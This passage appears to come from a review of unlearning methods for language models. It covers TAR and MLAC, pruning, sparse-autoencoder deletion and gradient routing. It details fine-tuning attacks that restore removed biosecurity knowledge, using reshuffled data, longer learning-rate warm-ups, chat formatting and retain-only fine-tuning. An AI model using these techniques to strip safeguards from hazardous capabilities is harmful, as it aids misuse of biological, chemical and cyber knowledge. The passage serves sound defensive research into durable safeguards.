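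A successful probe doesn't show which weights produce the answer. Rupa and Andy removed the direction their probe used at one layer of Pythia-70M. The gap at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model recited the memorised texts almost as well as before. The pattern that distinguishes memorised text is therefore largely separate from the mechanism that recites it, so an attack or defence aimed at one may not affect the other.

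A failed probe shows only that this type of probe found nothing in the layers, positions and prompts tested. PGA trained Pythia-70M to defeat probes that use the last token. When Rupa and Andy averaged the activations over all the tokens, a new linear probe scored between 91% and 96% at the middle layers. After they extended the training to cover these averages, linear probes fell to about 55%, but the best nonlinear classifier still reached 70–79%.

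A probe that scores below chance can still distinguish the texts. After PGA, a new probe at Pythia-70M's last layer classified every held-out text wrongly, for a score of 0%, but reversing its answers gives 100%. Rupa and Andy therefore report whichever is higher, the accuracy or its complement. When there are few texts, this correction also raises the scores of useless probes. With seven texts, a probe that guesses at random averages 66% after correction, and the best of several layers can easily reach 93% by luck. The original Pythia model also scored 93%, so at that scale the test can hardly distinguish memorisation from coincidence.

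## What changes when a model is trained against simulated attacks?

TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Models trained this way withstood many attacks that reversed RMU, but other researchers recovered most of the lost accuracy by changing how they fine-tuned the models.

### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed an early version of this idea in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted a model that stays useful for its intended tasks but takes so many examples or so much compute to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would rather start from scratch. Their experiment measured only the number of examples needed.

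Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) has two nested loops. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps. The outer loop then changes the original weights to make the fine-tuned copy worse at that task, while keeping the original good at the desired one. Meta-learning is normally used to find starting weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly, but MLAC uses it to find starting weights from which one particular task is hard to learn.

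Henderson and colleagues tested the method on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies. The desired task was to identify each person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. They replaced pronouns with "they" or "their" because otherwise even a model with random weights could learn the blocked task from ten examples. The attacker had 50 attempts to find good fine-tuning settings.

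The MLAC model learned to identify gender about as poorly as a model with random weights, no matter how much data the attacker had. An older method, which strips gender information from a model's representations without simulating any attack, did not visibly hinder the attacker. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning during training was enough for the model to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps. But the experiment only tried to block one yes-or-no label in a tiny model, which is much simpler than removing thousands of separate facts from a model with billions of weights.

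### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed TAR for large language models and tested it mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training begins with an initial safeguard called Random Mapping. Like RMU, it pushes activations on forget text towards random vectors, but each token has its own vector instead of sharing one with all the others. The second phase repeats these steps 750 times:

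1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At regular points along this run, measure a tamper-resistance loss on forget text that the simulated attacker didn't train on.
3. Measure a retain loss on the original model.
4. Throw away the copy and use the gradients of both losses to update the original.

The whole objective is

min over θ of [ λ_TR · E_attack L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ) ]

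where θ is the model's weights, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and the two λs set the balance between resistance and usefulness. The retain loss adds the ordinary loss on retain text to a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text. For biosecurity, the simulated attacks used two collections of forget text and a sequence of retain text followed by forget text, each at two learning rates.

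The gradient in the fourth step is an approximation. Let δ be the total change that the attack makes to the weights, so that the loss after the attack is L_TR(θ + δ). Changing θ affects this loss directly, but it also affects δ, because an attack that starts elsewhere takes a different path. Accounting for the second effect would mean differentiating through all 64 steps, which takes too much memory and computation in a model this large. TAR treats δ as a constant and uses only

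∇L_TR(θ + δ)

which is called a first-order gradient. For example, suppose a weight starts at 1.0 and the attack moves it to 1.5. If the gradient at 1.5 calls for lowering the weight by 0.1, TAR lowers the original from 1.0 to 0.9.

Even with this shortcut, TAR takes a lot of compute. Simulating a 64-step attack 750 times takes 48,000 fine-tuning steps, many more than most attackers would need.

### Why maximising entropy works better

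MLAC trains the model to maximise the attacker's loss, which for a language model is the ordinary training loss, the cross-entropy −log p_y. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the loss extremely high in the first step or so of the simulated attack, but the loss then fell quickly and stayed low for the rest of the run.

Averaging the attacker's loss over the run can hide this failure, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and a huge loss at the start can offset low ones later. For example, losses of 41, 2, 2 and 2 at four points in the run have the same average as four losses of 11.75, but in the first case the attacker has recovered by the second measurement.

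TAR maximises entropy instead, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens:

H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is log(128,256), or about 11.76. The average over the run can reach this maximum only if the model still gives every token equal probability at every point. The attacker's cross-entropy is then also about 11.76, whatever the correct token is. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed from beginning to end.

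Tamirisa and colleagues also capped the cross-entropy in their comparison and the attacker still recovered, so the upper limit can't be the only reason. Another likely reason is that a model can have a high cross-entropy by being confidently wrong. If it gives nearly all its probability to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, its cross-entropy on "Canberra" is very high but its entropy is close to zero. Maximising entropy rules this out, because the model must have no preference between answers even after the attack.

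The resistance lasted beyond the 64 steps that TAR simulated. In one attack of 1,000 steps, the model's entropy stayed near the maximum for about 200 steps, and the attacker's loss never fell below 7. On a model unlearned with LLMU, the same attack took fewer than 20 steps to lower the loss enough to recover the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues also compared runs that simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and found that simulating longer attacks made the resistance last longer.

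### Results over 26 attacks

In the main test, each biosecurity model faced 26 attacks, which used 500 steps of fine-tuning by default. The chemistry and cybersecurity models faced 24. The table shows accuracy on WMDP before the attacks and average accuracy after them. General accuracy is the score on MMLU before the attacks, excluding the subjects closest to the forgotten topic.

| Topic | Model | General accuracy | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack | Share of the gap recovered |
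|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Original | 67.3% | 70.5% | – | – |
| Biosecurity | LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% | 77% |
| Biosecurity | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 86% |
| Biosecurity | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 17% |
| Chemistry | Original | 68.2% | 47.8% | – | – |
| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 91% |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% | None |
| Cybersecurity | Original | 68.2% | 46.4% | – | – |
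| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 75% |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 22% |

On all three topics, models trained with TAR recovered much less of the removed knowledge than models trained with the other methods, but they also lost much more general accuracy. The biosecurity model lost 12.6 points, about 30% of what the original model scored above chance.

The resistance came from training against simulated attacks. With Random Mapping alone, biosecurity accuracy rose from 27.3% before the test attacks to 61.6% after them, so the initial safeguard was almost as easy to reverse as RMU. Lowering λ_TR, the weight on the tamper-resistance loss, from 4 to 1 raised general accuracy to 62.5%, but it also raised biosecurity accuracy after the test attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%.

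Adapting MLAC to the same language model worked less well. The resulting model's general accuracy was only 49.1%, and attacks raised its biosecurity accuracy from 31.2% to 50.6%.

The average obscures some successful attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was weaker against attacks that used certain learning rates or low-rank adapters, which train only a small set of added weights. Only two of the 26 attacks used adapters, while 20 trained on the same collection of forget text. If 24 attacks left accuracy at 30% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be only 32.7%, but a real attacker would choose one of the two that worked.

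TAR also did best against attacks similar to those simulated in its training. An earlier version wasn't trained against attacks that combine retain text and forget text, and two such attacks raised its biosecurity accuracy to an average of 58.7%. Adding a similar attack to the simulations cut the average to 29.7%. This shows that a developer can repair a weakness, but only after finding it.

### What happened when others repeated the attacks

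The first version of the TAR paper reported resistance to 28 attacks, some as long as 5,000 steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested the published biosecurity models. They used only fine-tuning attacks, which TAR was meant to resist, and mostly made small changes to the original experiments.

In one variation, researchers repeated three of the original 1,000-step attacks five times each, shuffling the training data into a different order every time. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45% accuracy. In the new runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the original Llama's accuracy. An attacker could therefore defeat TAR by running the same attack a few times and keeping the best model.

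Tamirisa and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a software library that had replaced their random seeds with a default one. As a result, their test attacks had presented the data only in orders already used during TAR training. After correcting this, they found that resistance still held for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks but varied widely by 1,000 steps. The table above shows the corrected results, and they claim in the revised paper resistance to hundreds of steps, not thousands.

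Attacks also became more reliable and generally more successful when Qi and colleagues replaced TAR's own fine-tuning program with a standard one from Hugging Face.

Changing the learning-rate schedule was even more effective. Many training runs begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually from a very low value. One of the original attacks, which used 30 warm-up steps and then a constant rate, sometimes failed. With 100 warm-up steps and a gradual decrease afterwards, it consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy.

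Qi and colleagues found out why by plotting the size of the gradients. In the original attack, the first few gradients were very large and the loss rose sharply. They suspect that these gradients changed the weights so much that the model broke before it could relearn anything. With a longer warm-up, which keeps the first updates small, the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

The first published TAR model had a weakness that could be exploited without fine-tuning. The model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the usual test format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's chat format and had GPT-4o or a person read the written answers. Tamirisa and colleagues found that biology text had contaminated the retain set, so training had been preserving some of what it was supposed to remove. They released a second model trained on cleaned data, and the chat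 format no longer raised the score.

The shuffling and warm-up experiments used the second model, so cleaning the data didn't prevent relearning. It also damaged answers about ordinary biology. Qi and colleagues asked 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure how improbable the text of the answers was. This score, called perplexity, was 3.8 for the original Llama, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second, which often answered with nonsense. Accuracy fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on a school maths test and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a programming test. These results are consistent with the low fluency scores that Che and colleagues found and the drop in general knowledge that Hossain and colleagues measured.

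RepNoise, which pushes activations towards random noise, was no more robust. Shuffling the data was enough for some of the original attacks to succeed, and fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the model's tendency to answer harmful questions.

Training a model to resist fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that it will resist other attacks. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that simple methods could get harmful answers from defended models without further training. TAR held up better than the other main defence in the study. However, the version tested protects refusals rather than unlearning knowledge, so the result is only indirect evidence about hidden knowledge.

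### Is the knowledge gone or only harder to reach?

TAR may have left the knowledge in the weights and made it harder for fine-tuning to recover. Or the simulated attacks may have exposed hidden knowledge, allowing training to erase more of it.

Qi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for obstruction. They fine-tuned the TAR model only on the retain set, with the longer warm-up, and largely restored its accuracy on the biosecurity questions. Since this attack used no forget text, most of the knowledge was probably still in the model.

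The exploding gradients support the same conclusion. A model with two weights shows how training can become unstable without any loss of knowledge. The model's output is a × b, both weights start at 1, and an attacker wants to raise the output to 2. With a squared-error loss, ½(ab − 2)², and a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves both weights to 1.1 and the output to 1.21, which is closer to the target.

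Now let a be 100 and b be 0.01. The output is still 1, but the gradient for b is 100 times as large as before. One step at the same learning rate moves b to 10.01 and the output to about 1,001. With a learning rate of 0.0001, however, one step moves b to 0.02 and the output to 2, as the attacker wanted. The rescaling removed nothing from the model and stopped only an attacker who started with steps that were too large.

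Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, built a defence for real models on a similar principle. Their method, SpecDef, greatly increases how strongly some weight matrices stretch their inputs, then adds layers that cancel the effect. The model's outputs stay the same, but stable fine-tuning needs a much lower learning rate. In a large model, a rate low enough for the steepest directions barely changes the model along the others, so training slows down. They also proved that an attacker who knows enough about such a defence can restore fast training by making the model larger, and that the resources this takes grow only in proportion to the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of defences that slow training. If TAR's resistance comes mainly from unstable or slow training, it may have the same weakness.

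Tamirisa and colleagues also trained a model only against simulated attacks, without the initial safeguard. Its score on the biosecurity questions fell from 47.3% before the test attacks to an average of 35.5% afterwards, even though the attacks trained it on biology text. The model clearly still had some of the knowledge before the attacks, which damaged either that knowledge or the model's ability to use it. The researchers note that when TAR keeps accuracy on hazardous questions low after an attack, general accuracy is low too. In those cases the attacker ends up with a broken model, which is closer to Henderson and colleagues' idea of self-destruction than to forgetting.

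*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang et al., 2025) offers the more optimistic explanation. It suggests that ordinary unlearning deactivates the parts of a model that hold the knowledge, and that training can't erase them while they are inactive. A simulated attack reactivates those parts in a copy of the model, so the gradient can target them again and training can erase more.

A single neuron illustrates the problem. Suppose it computes

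output = max(0, w · h) × v

where h is the activation it reads, w is the pattern it responds to, and v is what it writes back to the residual stream. If unlearning makes w · h negative on forget text, the neuron writes nothing, and the gradients for both w and v are zero. Further unlearning leaves v alone even if it still encodes part of a fact. A simulated attacker can change earlier layers so that h changes and w · h becomes positive again. The gradient at that point reaches v, and the training program can apply it to the original model. (Many current models use smoother neurons, whose gradients become very small instead of exactly zero.)

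MUDMAN, a method from Sondej and colleagues, trains one simulated attacker for a long time instead of many attackers briefly, and computes the unlearning gradient at the attacker's weights. To limit harm to other abilities, it changes a weight only when unlearning and ordinary training on retain text would move that weight in the same direction. It also rescales the unlearning gradient so that it doesn't shrink as training continues.

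In tests on three small models, the largest with a billion weights, MUDMAN outperformed an adapted version of TAR by 40%. That version lacked TAR's initial safeguard, so the result doesn't show how MUDMAN would compare with the full method. Most of the 40% improvement came from leaving conflicting weights unchanged. Removing the simulated attacks usually made MUDMAN less robust, most clearly on hazardous biology, but made no significant difference in some of the other experiments.

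These results show that simulated attacks can help, but not that they help by reactivating dormant neurons. MUDMAN's score is the model's loss or accuracy after a fixed amount of relearning, and it would improve whether the method erased knowledge or only made it harder to access. The paper also observes that inactive neurons are hard to retrain, and for this reason recommends changing the weights that can switch neurons off. Dormancy could therefore protect knowledge from unlearning and also keep an attacker from recovering it. Which effect matters more depends on how easily changes elsewhere in the model can reactivate the neuron. CIR, which two of the same researchers developed later, resists relearning well without simulated attacks, so they aren't essential for that resistance.

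TAR's first-order gradient gives the optimistic explanation some support, because it pushes toward less knowledge at the attacked weights and leaves out the term that would reward making the attacker's path more difficult. But repeated updates can still produce weights from which fine-tuning is unstable, and Qi and colleagues' gradient plots suggest that this happened in TAR. For the published TAR models, obstruction explains the evidence better. The dormant-neuron hypothesis could still be right about MUDMAN, or about part of what happens during TAR training.

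Sondej and colleagues name Deeb and Roger's test, RTT, as a way to settle the question. The retraining should use a long warm-up and several data orders, because otherwise a low score could mean the training failed. The case for removal becomes much stronger if the model learns the facts it trains on and keeps its general ability but does not recover the held-out facts.

As a baseline, developers could also apply the same simulated attacks to a model that had never learned the facts, then compare how quickly it and the unlearned model learn them. Obstruction might slow both, but only a model with hidden knowledge should have a head start. Researchers could also test the dormant-neuron hypothesis directly by recording which neurons become inactive during ordinary unlearning, whether the simulated attacker reactivates them, and whether their weights then lose the information they held.

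One experiment shows that any obstruction in TAR doesn't block all learning equally. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biosecurity model on economics texts, its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions and only from 28.1% to 30.1% on biosecurity questions. But they used a tenth of the learning rate used in many of their attacks, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen at a rate high enough to cause instability.

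### Is a higher cost enough?

Defenders of these methods can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be permanent to be useful. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get around TAR, but argue that it increases the resources they need at the outset and should supplement other protections. Qi and colleagues agree that such defences may do this in some cases. They compare the problem to rating a safe, where a TL-15 rating means that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. They want developers of AI safeguards to be as specific about which attacks their methods resist and for how long.

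Rosati and colleagues measured how many steps it took to bring the biology accuracy of unlearned Llama-3.1-8B models back to roughly 60%. The table gives averages for three methods.

| Learning rate | RMU | GradDiff | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 40 steps | 223 steps | 126 steps |
| 0.000008 | 33 steps | 90 steps | 76 steps |
| 0.00001 | 30 steps | 70 steps | 66 steps |
| 0.00003 | 23 steps | 50 steps | 66 steps |

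TAR took two to three times as many steps to reverse as RMU, but had no clear advantage over GradDiff, whose results varied a lot between runs. At a still lower rate of 0.000001, TAR was clearly harder to reverse than both. After 510 steps its accuracy was 31%, compared with 44% for GradDiff and 56% for RMU. But an attacker can choose a higher rate, and at most of the rates in the table TAR took fewer than 100 steps to reverse. At the fine-tuning prices Casper and colleagues estimate, the extra computing cost is trivial.

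Skill may be a greater obstacle, since an attacker has to find settings that work, but this protection weakens once someone publishes those settings. TAR might still stop people from restoring hazardous knowledge by accident, although Qi and colleagues' attack with retain text shows that training on apparently harmless material can restore it. Tamirisa and colleagues also warn that if an innocent user's fine-tuning data happens to include forget text, the model may perform poorly.

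In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made removed knowledge harder to restore in small models, with less damage to the model and without simulating attacks. They removed medical documents from the pretraining data, then interrupted ordinary pretraining every 50 steps for one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring the model's loss on such text down to that of a model trained on all the data.

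A model with a billion weights whose training data had only been filtered needed about 0.10 million tokens to learn the removed material. Adding RMU after pretraining raised this to 0.15 million, while gradient ascent during pretraining raised it to 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as filtering alone. With gradient ascent, loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than in the model trained on everything. The advantage over filtering grew with model size, from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest.

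Developers can't apply this method to a model they have already trained, and nobody knows whether the trend continues in much larger models. The attack also still required little text. The developer trained the largest model on roughly 20 billion tokens, and the attacker needed only about 0.01% of that amount.

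## Does deleting the weights that hold the knowledge stop it returning?

Deleting the weights usually doesn't stop the knowledge returning if the developer picks them after training. It is hard to find every weight that holds a piece of knowledge, and the ones the developer finds may only control whether the model uses it. Deletion works much better when the developer decides before training which weights will store the forget set.

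### Scoring neurons and setting them to zero

Deletion after training, also called pruning, has three steps. The developer scores each neuron by its importance to the forget set, sets the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero, and measures what the model has lost on the forget set and on everything else. A simple score compares a neuron's responses to two kinds of text:

score = |average activation on forget text − average activation on other text|

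A neuron that averages 4.0 on place names and 0.5 on other words scores 3.5.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, used a score of this kind on small language models that they had fine-tuned to label names in text. They zeroed the half of each model's neurons that scored highest for place names, then retrained the model on the same task. In DistilBERT, which has 66 million weights, zeroing the neurons cut the F1 score (a measure of labelling accuracy from 0 to 1) from 0.937 to 0.034. Two epochs of retraining raised it to 0.915, recovering about 98% of the loss.

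The concept returned in a different part of the model. The neurons that responded most to place names were in later layers before pruning and in earlier layers after retraining. The neurons that now represented the concept had often responded to related words already. They still did, so deleting them in a second round would probably damage other abilities too.

These results are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than they look. The retraining data contained labelled place names, and the original fine-tuning took only three epochs, so the model may have relearned much of the task from scratch. The scores may also have picked the wrong neurons. In DistilGPT2, deleting the neurons that scored highest for place names lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Lo and colleagues regard this as expected, but if the scores had found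 the neurons that the task depends on, deleting them should have lowered F1 more than deleting random ones.

### Spare copies of a fact

Scoring neurons individually can miss a fact that the model stores more than once. Suppose two neurons each add 4 to the score for Canberra, and Canberra needs only 3 to beat Sydney. Deleting either neuron alone leaves the answer unchanged, so a developer who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Testing pairs would show that they do, but 10,000 neurons form about 50 million pairs, and a fact may have more than two copies.

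Some researchers delete learned features instead of neurons, since a single feature often has a clearer meaning than a single neuron. They find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a list of thousands. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) selected features in small Gemma models that were often active on hazardous biology text but rarely on ordinary text. Setting these features to zero had little effect. Forcing them to negative values did lower the models' scores, but doing this to several features at once had side effects at least as large as RMU's. A strongly negative value adds an unusual pattern to the activations, so this method is closer to RMU's scrambling than to deletion.

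### Deleting the switch instead of the knowledge

Even when deletion has a clear effect, the deleted part may not be where the knowledge is. In 2026, *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reported that suppressing a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, stopped the model from producing French. The model still understood French, and its MMLU score held up. The feature evidently affected which language the model wrote in, while the knowledge of French was elsewhere.

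The unlearning would have looked successful if the model had been tested only with prompts to write in French. However, the experiment concerns one feature, and a language may be easier to separate from the mechanism that activates it than a fact is.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies how this can happen in networks small enough to follow by hand. Suppose a network has to store two features, A and B, in one number:

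h = a − b

The model computes its output for A as max(0, h) and its output for B as max(0, −h + bias), where the bias starts at 0. If b is 2 and a is 0, then h is −2 and the output for B is 2. Changing the bias to −5 makes the output for B zero and doesn't change the output for A. But h is still −2, so anyone who restores the bias gets B back. Deleting h would remove B permanently, but it would also remove A.

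Training that aims to suppress B and preserve A therefore favors changing the bias and leaving h intact. But the study also found that training the network's other outputs can weaken B internally, even when the loss ignores B's own output, so the suppressed feature may not stay intact.

### Do unlearning methods find the right weights?

Nobody knows exactly where an ordinary language model stores a given fact, so it is hard to check whether an unlearning method changed the right weights. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing where the facts would be stored. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on the personal details of six groups of invented people. Text about each group could change only that group's own 5% of the weights, chosen at random from those made available for this purpose. Three groups formed the forget set and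 the other three formed the retain set.

They then ran three unlearning methods and scored every weight by how much, or in what direction, the method had changed it. They measured precision as the probability that a random weight from the forget groups' share scores higher than a random weight from outside it. A method that ignores location gets 0.5.

In the smaller model, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which are both designed to locate knowledge before editing it, scored 0.50. SimNPO, which has no such step, scored 0.52. For comparison, Boglioni and colleagues gave GradDiff an unfair advantage by restricting its changes to the weights known to hold the forget set. As one would expect, it scored higher, at 0.91.

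Next, they fine-tuned the unlearned models on details of other people and asked for each forgotten email address 200 times. The version of GradDiff that was given the location of the knowledge leaked the fewest addresses, while MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked many. AlphaEdit had removed little to begin with, so its leaks are weak evidence that unlearning was reversed. MemFlex's leaks are stronger evidence, because in the larger model it had removed nearly all the addresses before the fine-tuning.

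Knowing the location therefore seems to make unlearning last longer, but other things matter too. SimNPO's changes were almost as poorly targeted as MemFlex's, yet it leaked far less, and for phone numbers and driving licences it did as well as the method that was given the location. The methods also use different loss functions, so a run of GradDiff without the location would be needed to show how much of the benefit came from the location.

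### Choosing the location before training

The technique that planted those details can also serve as an unlearning method. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed steering what a model learns from the forget set into chosen weights, and deleting those weights when training ends. In the simplest form, each training step multiplies the gradient by a mask:

change in weights = −η · m(x) · g(x)

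Here g(x) is the ordinary gradient for text x, η is the learning rate, and m(x) is 1 for weights that training on x may change and 0 for the others. The model can still use all its weights to process the text, but it can store what it learns from x only in the weights where m(x) is 1.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a model with 28 million weights that learned to write children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, a tree or a woodland, about a fifth of the total. They added neurons to some layers and steered learning from selected words in these stories into those neurons. After training, they deleted the added neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage.

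When every forget story had a label, the model resisted relearning from 64 forget stories only about as well as one unlearned with RMU. This comparison corrects for the first model's general loss of quality. A model trained without the forget stories (data filtering) resisted relearning best.

When some forest stories were unlabelled, the ranking changed, and gradient routing did better than filtering both before and after the attack. Filtering let the unlabelled stories into ordinary training, where the model learned from them. With gradient routing, much of what the model learned from them still ended up in the extra neurons. Gradient routing also made the model worse on the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text routed.

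They also applied gradient routing to a model with 0.7 billion weights, directing the training updates from 20 words such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 increase on hazardous biology papers. After repair on web text and retraining on two of the biology papers, the web loss was 0.03 above its original level and the biology loss 0.18 above, so only a small part of the removal lasted.

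### Why unlabelled text goes to the same place

Cloud and colleagues call the benefit when labels are missing "absorption". In one experiment, they steered only the word "California" into the first entry of the residual stream, but "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became linked to that entry.

Absorption happens because ordinary training pushes less on an answer the more confident the model already is in it. Suppose labelled text has taught the chosen weights that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and the model now gives this answer a probability of 95%. When an unlabelled text mentions the same fact, the push is only 0.05. Without the chosen weights, the probability might be 10% and the push 0.9, and the rest of the model would have to learn the fact itself.

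In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the forget set. Unlabelled Spanish text did mainly update the weights set aside for Spanish. But both languages updated the remaining weights by similar amounts, so update size can't be the full explanation. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates matters too.

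They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the remaining weights. A model with 64 million weights was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, a leak of 0.7%. With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

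### Relearning after selective gradient masking

The method in these experiments, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), is a stricter form of gradient routing. It treats three kinds of training text differently:

- Text with a forget label changes only the weights set aside for it.
- Text with a retain label passes through the model with those weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
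- Unlabelled text trains the whole model in the usual way.

The retain texts prepare the model for the deletion, which should prevent some of the general damage that gradient routing caused in the 0.7-billion-weight model.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. Then they fine-tuned several models on an equal mix of biology and other articles until each predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia.

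| Model | Steps to relearn | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtered: no biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtered: no biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. An attacker needed about two thirds of that amount to undo SGTM and about a tenth to undo RMU. Each step used 260,000 biology tokens, so these step counts can't be compared with those from attacks that used small batches.

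SGTM resisted relearning partly because its model was slightly worse overall. Shilov and colleagues compared it with models trained on filtered data, which they stopped training early to match its general loss. The later part of SGTM's relearning curve then matched that of the model trained with the weaker filter, though it was still very different from RMU's. They measured recovery only by how well the models predicted text, because models this small answer WMDP questions too poorly for the scores to be meaningful.

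### Larger models and removable modules

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in models with up to 5 billion weights. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive topic, and a developer can later remove any of these modules. They measured knowledge as a compute ratio. A model with a ratio of 0.8 on a kind of text predicts that text as well as an ordinary model does after 80% of its training.

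The table shows results for a small model trained on children's stories, with four story topics that could be removed. The attack was 75 steps of fine-tuning on 128 passages from each removed topic. MaxEnt unlearns after training by making the model's predictions on the text to be forgotten as even as possible. LoRA trains a separate adapter for each topic on top of a frozen model that was not trained on any of the four topics.

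| Method | Other stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered model scored 0.78 on topics it had never seen, because most of what a model needs to predict a children's story is the same for every topic. Against that baseline, the attack restored MaxEnt almost to normal performance, while GRAM stayed at the filtered model's level. LoRA scored lower on removed topics partly because its model was weaker overall.

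The same pattern held in a model with 800 million weights, where the removable topics were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering, and fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. When only half the training data was labelled, GRAM's ratio on removed topics was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA.

LoRA succeeds with full labels even though it doesn't use gradient routing. In both approaches, the shared weights never had to store the topic, so removing the extra part leaves little behind. The separation doesn't have to be strict. In the 800-million-weight GRAM model, half of the training batches on sensitive topics also updated the shared weights, and removal still worked about as well as filtering.

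The attack in these larger tests used about half a million tokens per topic. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover more of the knowledge, as would also happen with a filtered model. They ran each of the two largest model sizes only once.

### Why separate storage forms

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) argues that removing memorised text after ordinary training is fundamentally limited, because the parts of a model that memorise text become entangled with the parts that generalise. It proposes giving memorised text its own neurons, called sinks, from the start of training. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) extend this to millions of separate sources and explain why facts end up in the sinks even when no one masks gradients by hand.

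In one experiment, a model with 1 billion weights was trained on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared neurons, active on every article, and 8,000 other neurons called sinks. Each article activated a fixed, random set of 100 sinks. A fact that appears in only one article sends the same learning signal to the shared neurons and to that article's sinks. But every other article also changes the shared neurons, while any given sink is active on only about 1 article in 80. The sinks learn the fact first because they get far less interference. Once the model predicts the fact correctly, the learning signal fades, and later articles overwrite whatever the shared neurons had learned of it. Facts that many articles repeat do accumulate in the shared neurons.

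With an article's sinks switched off, the model lost facts that appeared only in that article and kept facts that other articles also contained, much like a model retrained without the article. NPO and gradient ascent damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates.

Ghosal and colleagues also trained a model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, and compared it with one that had never seen the books. After switching off the sinks for the books, they fine-tuned both models on some of the books' text and tested them on the rest. Both learned at about the same speed, which is good evidence that the active part of the first model had kept nothing that helped it relearn the books faster. By contrast, fine-tuning reversed NPO on an ordinary model within 10 steps.

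### What it costs to arrange storage in advance

All of these methods require the developer to decide before training what might need to be removed. They can't be used on a model that already exists, and they can't handle a later removal request that cuts across the planned groups. They also need labels, although absorption makes missing labels less harmful.

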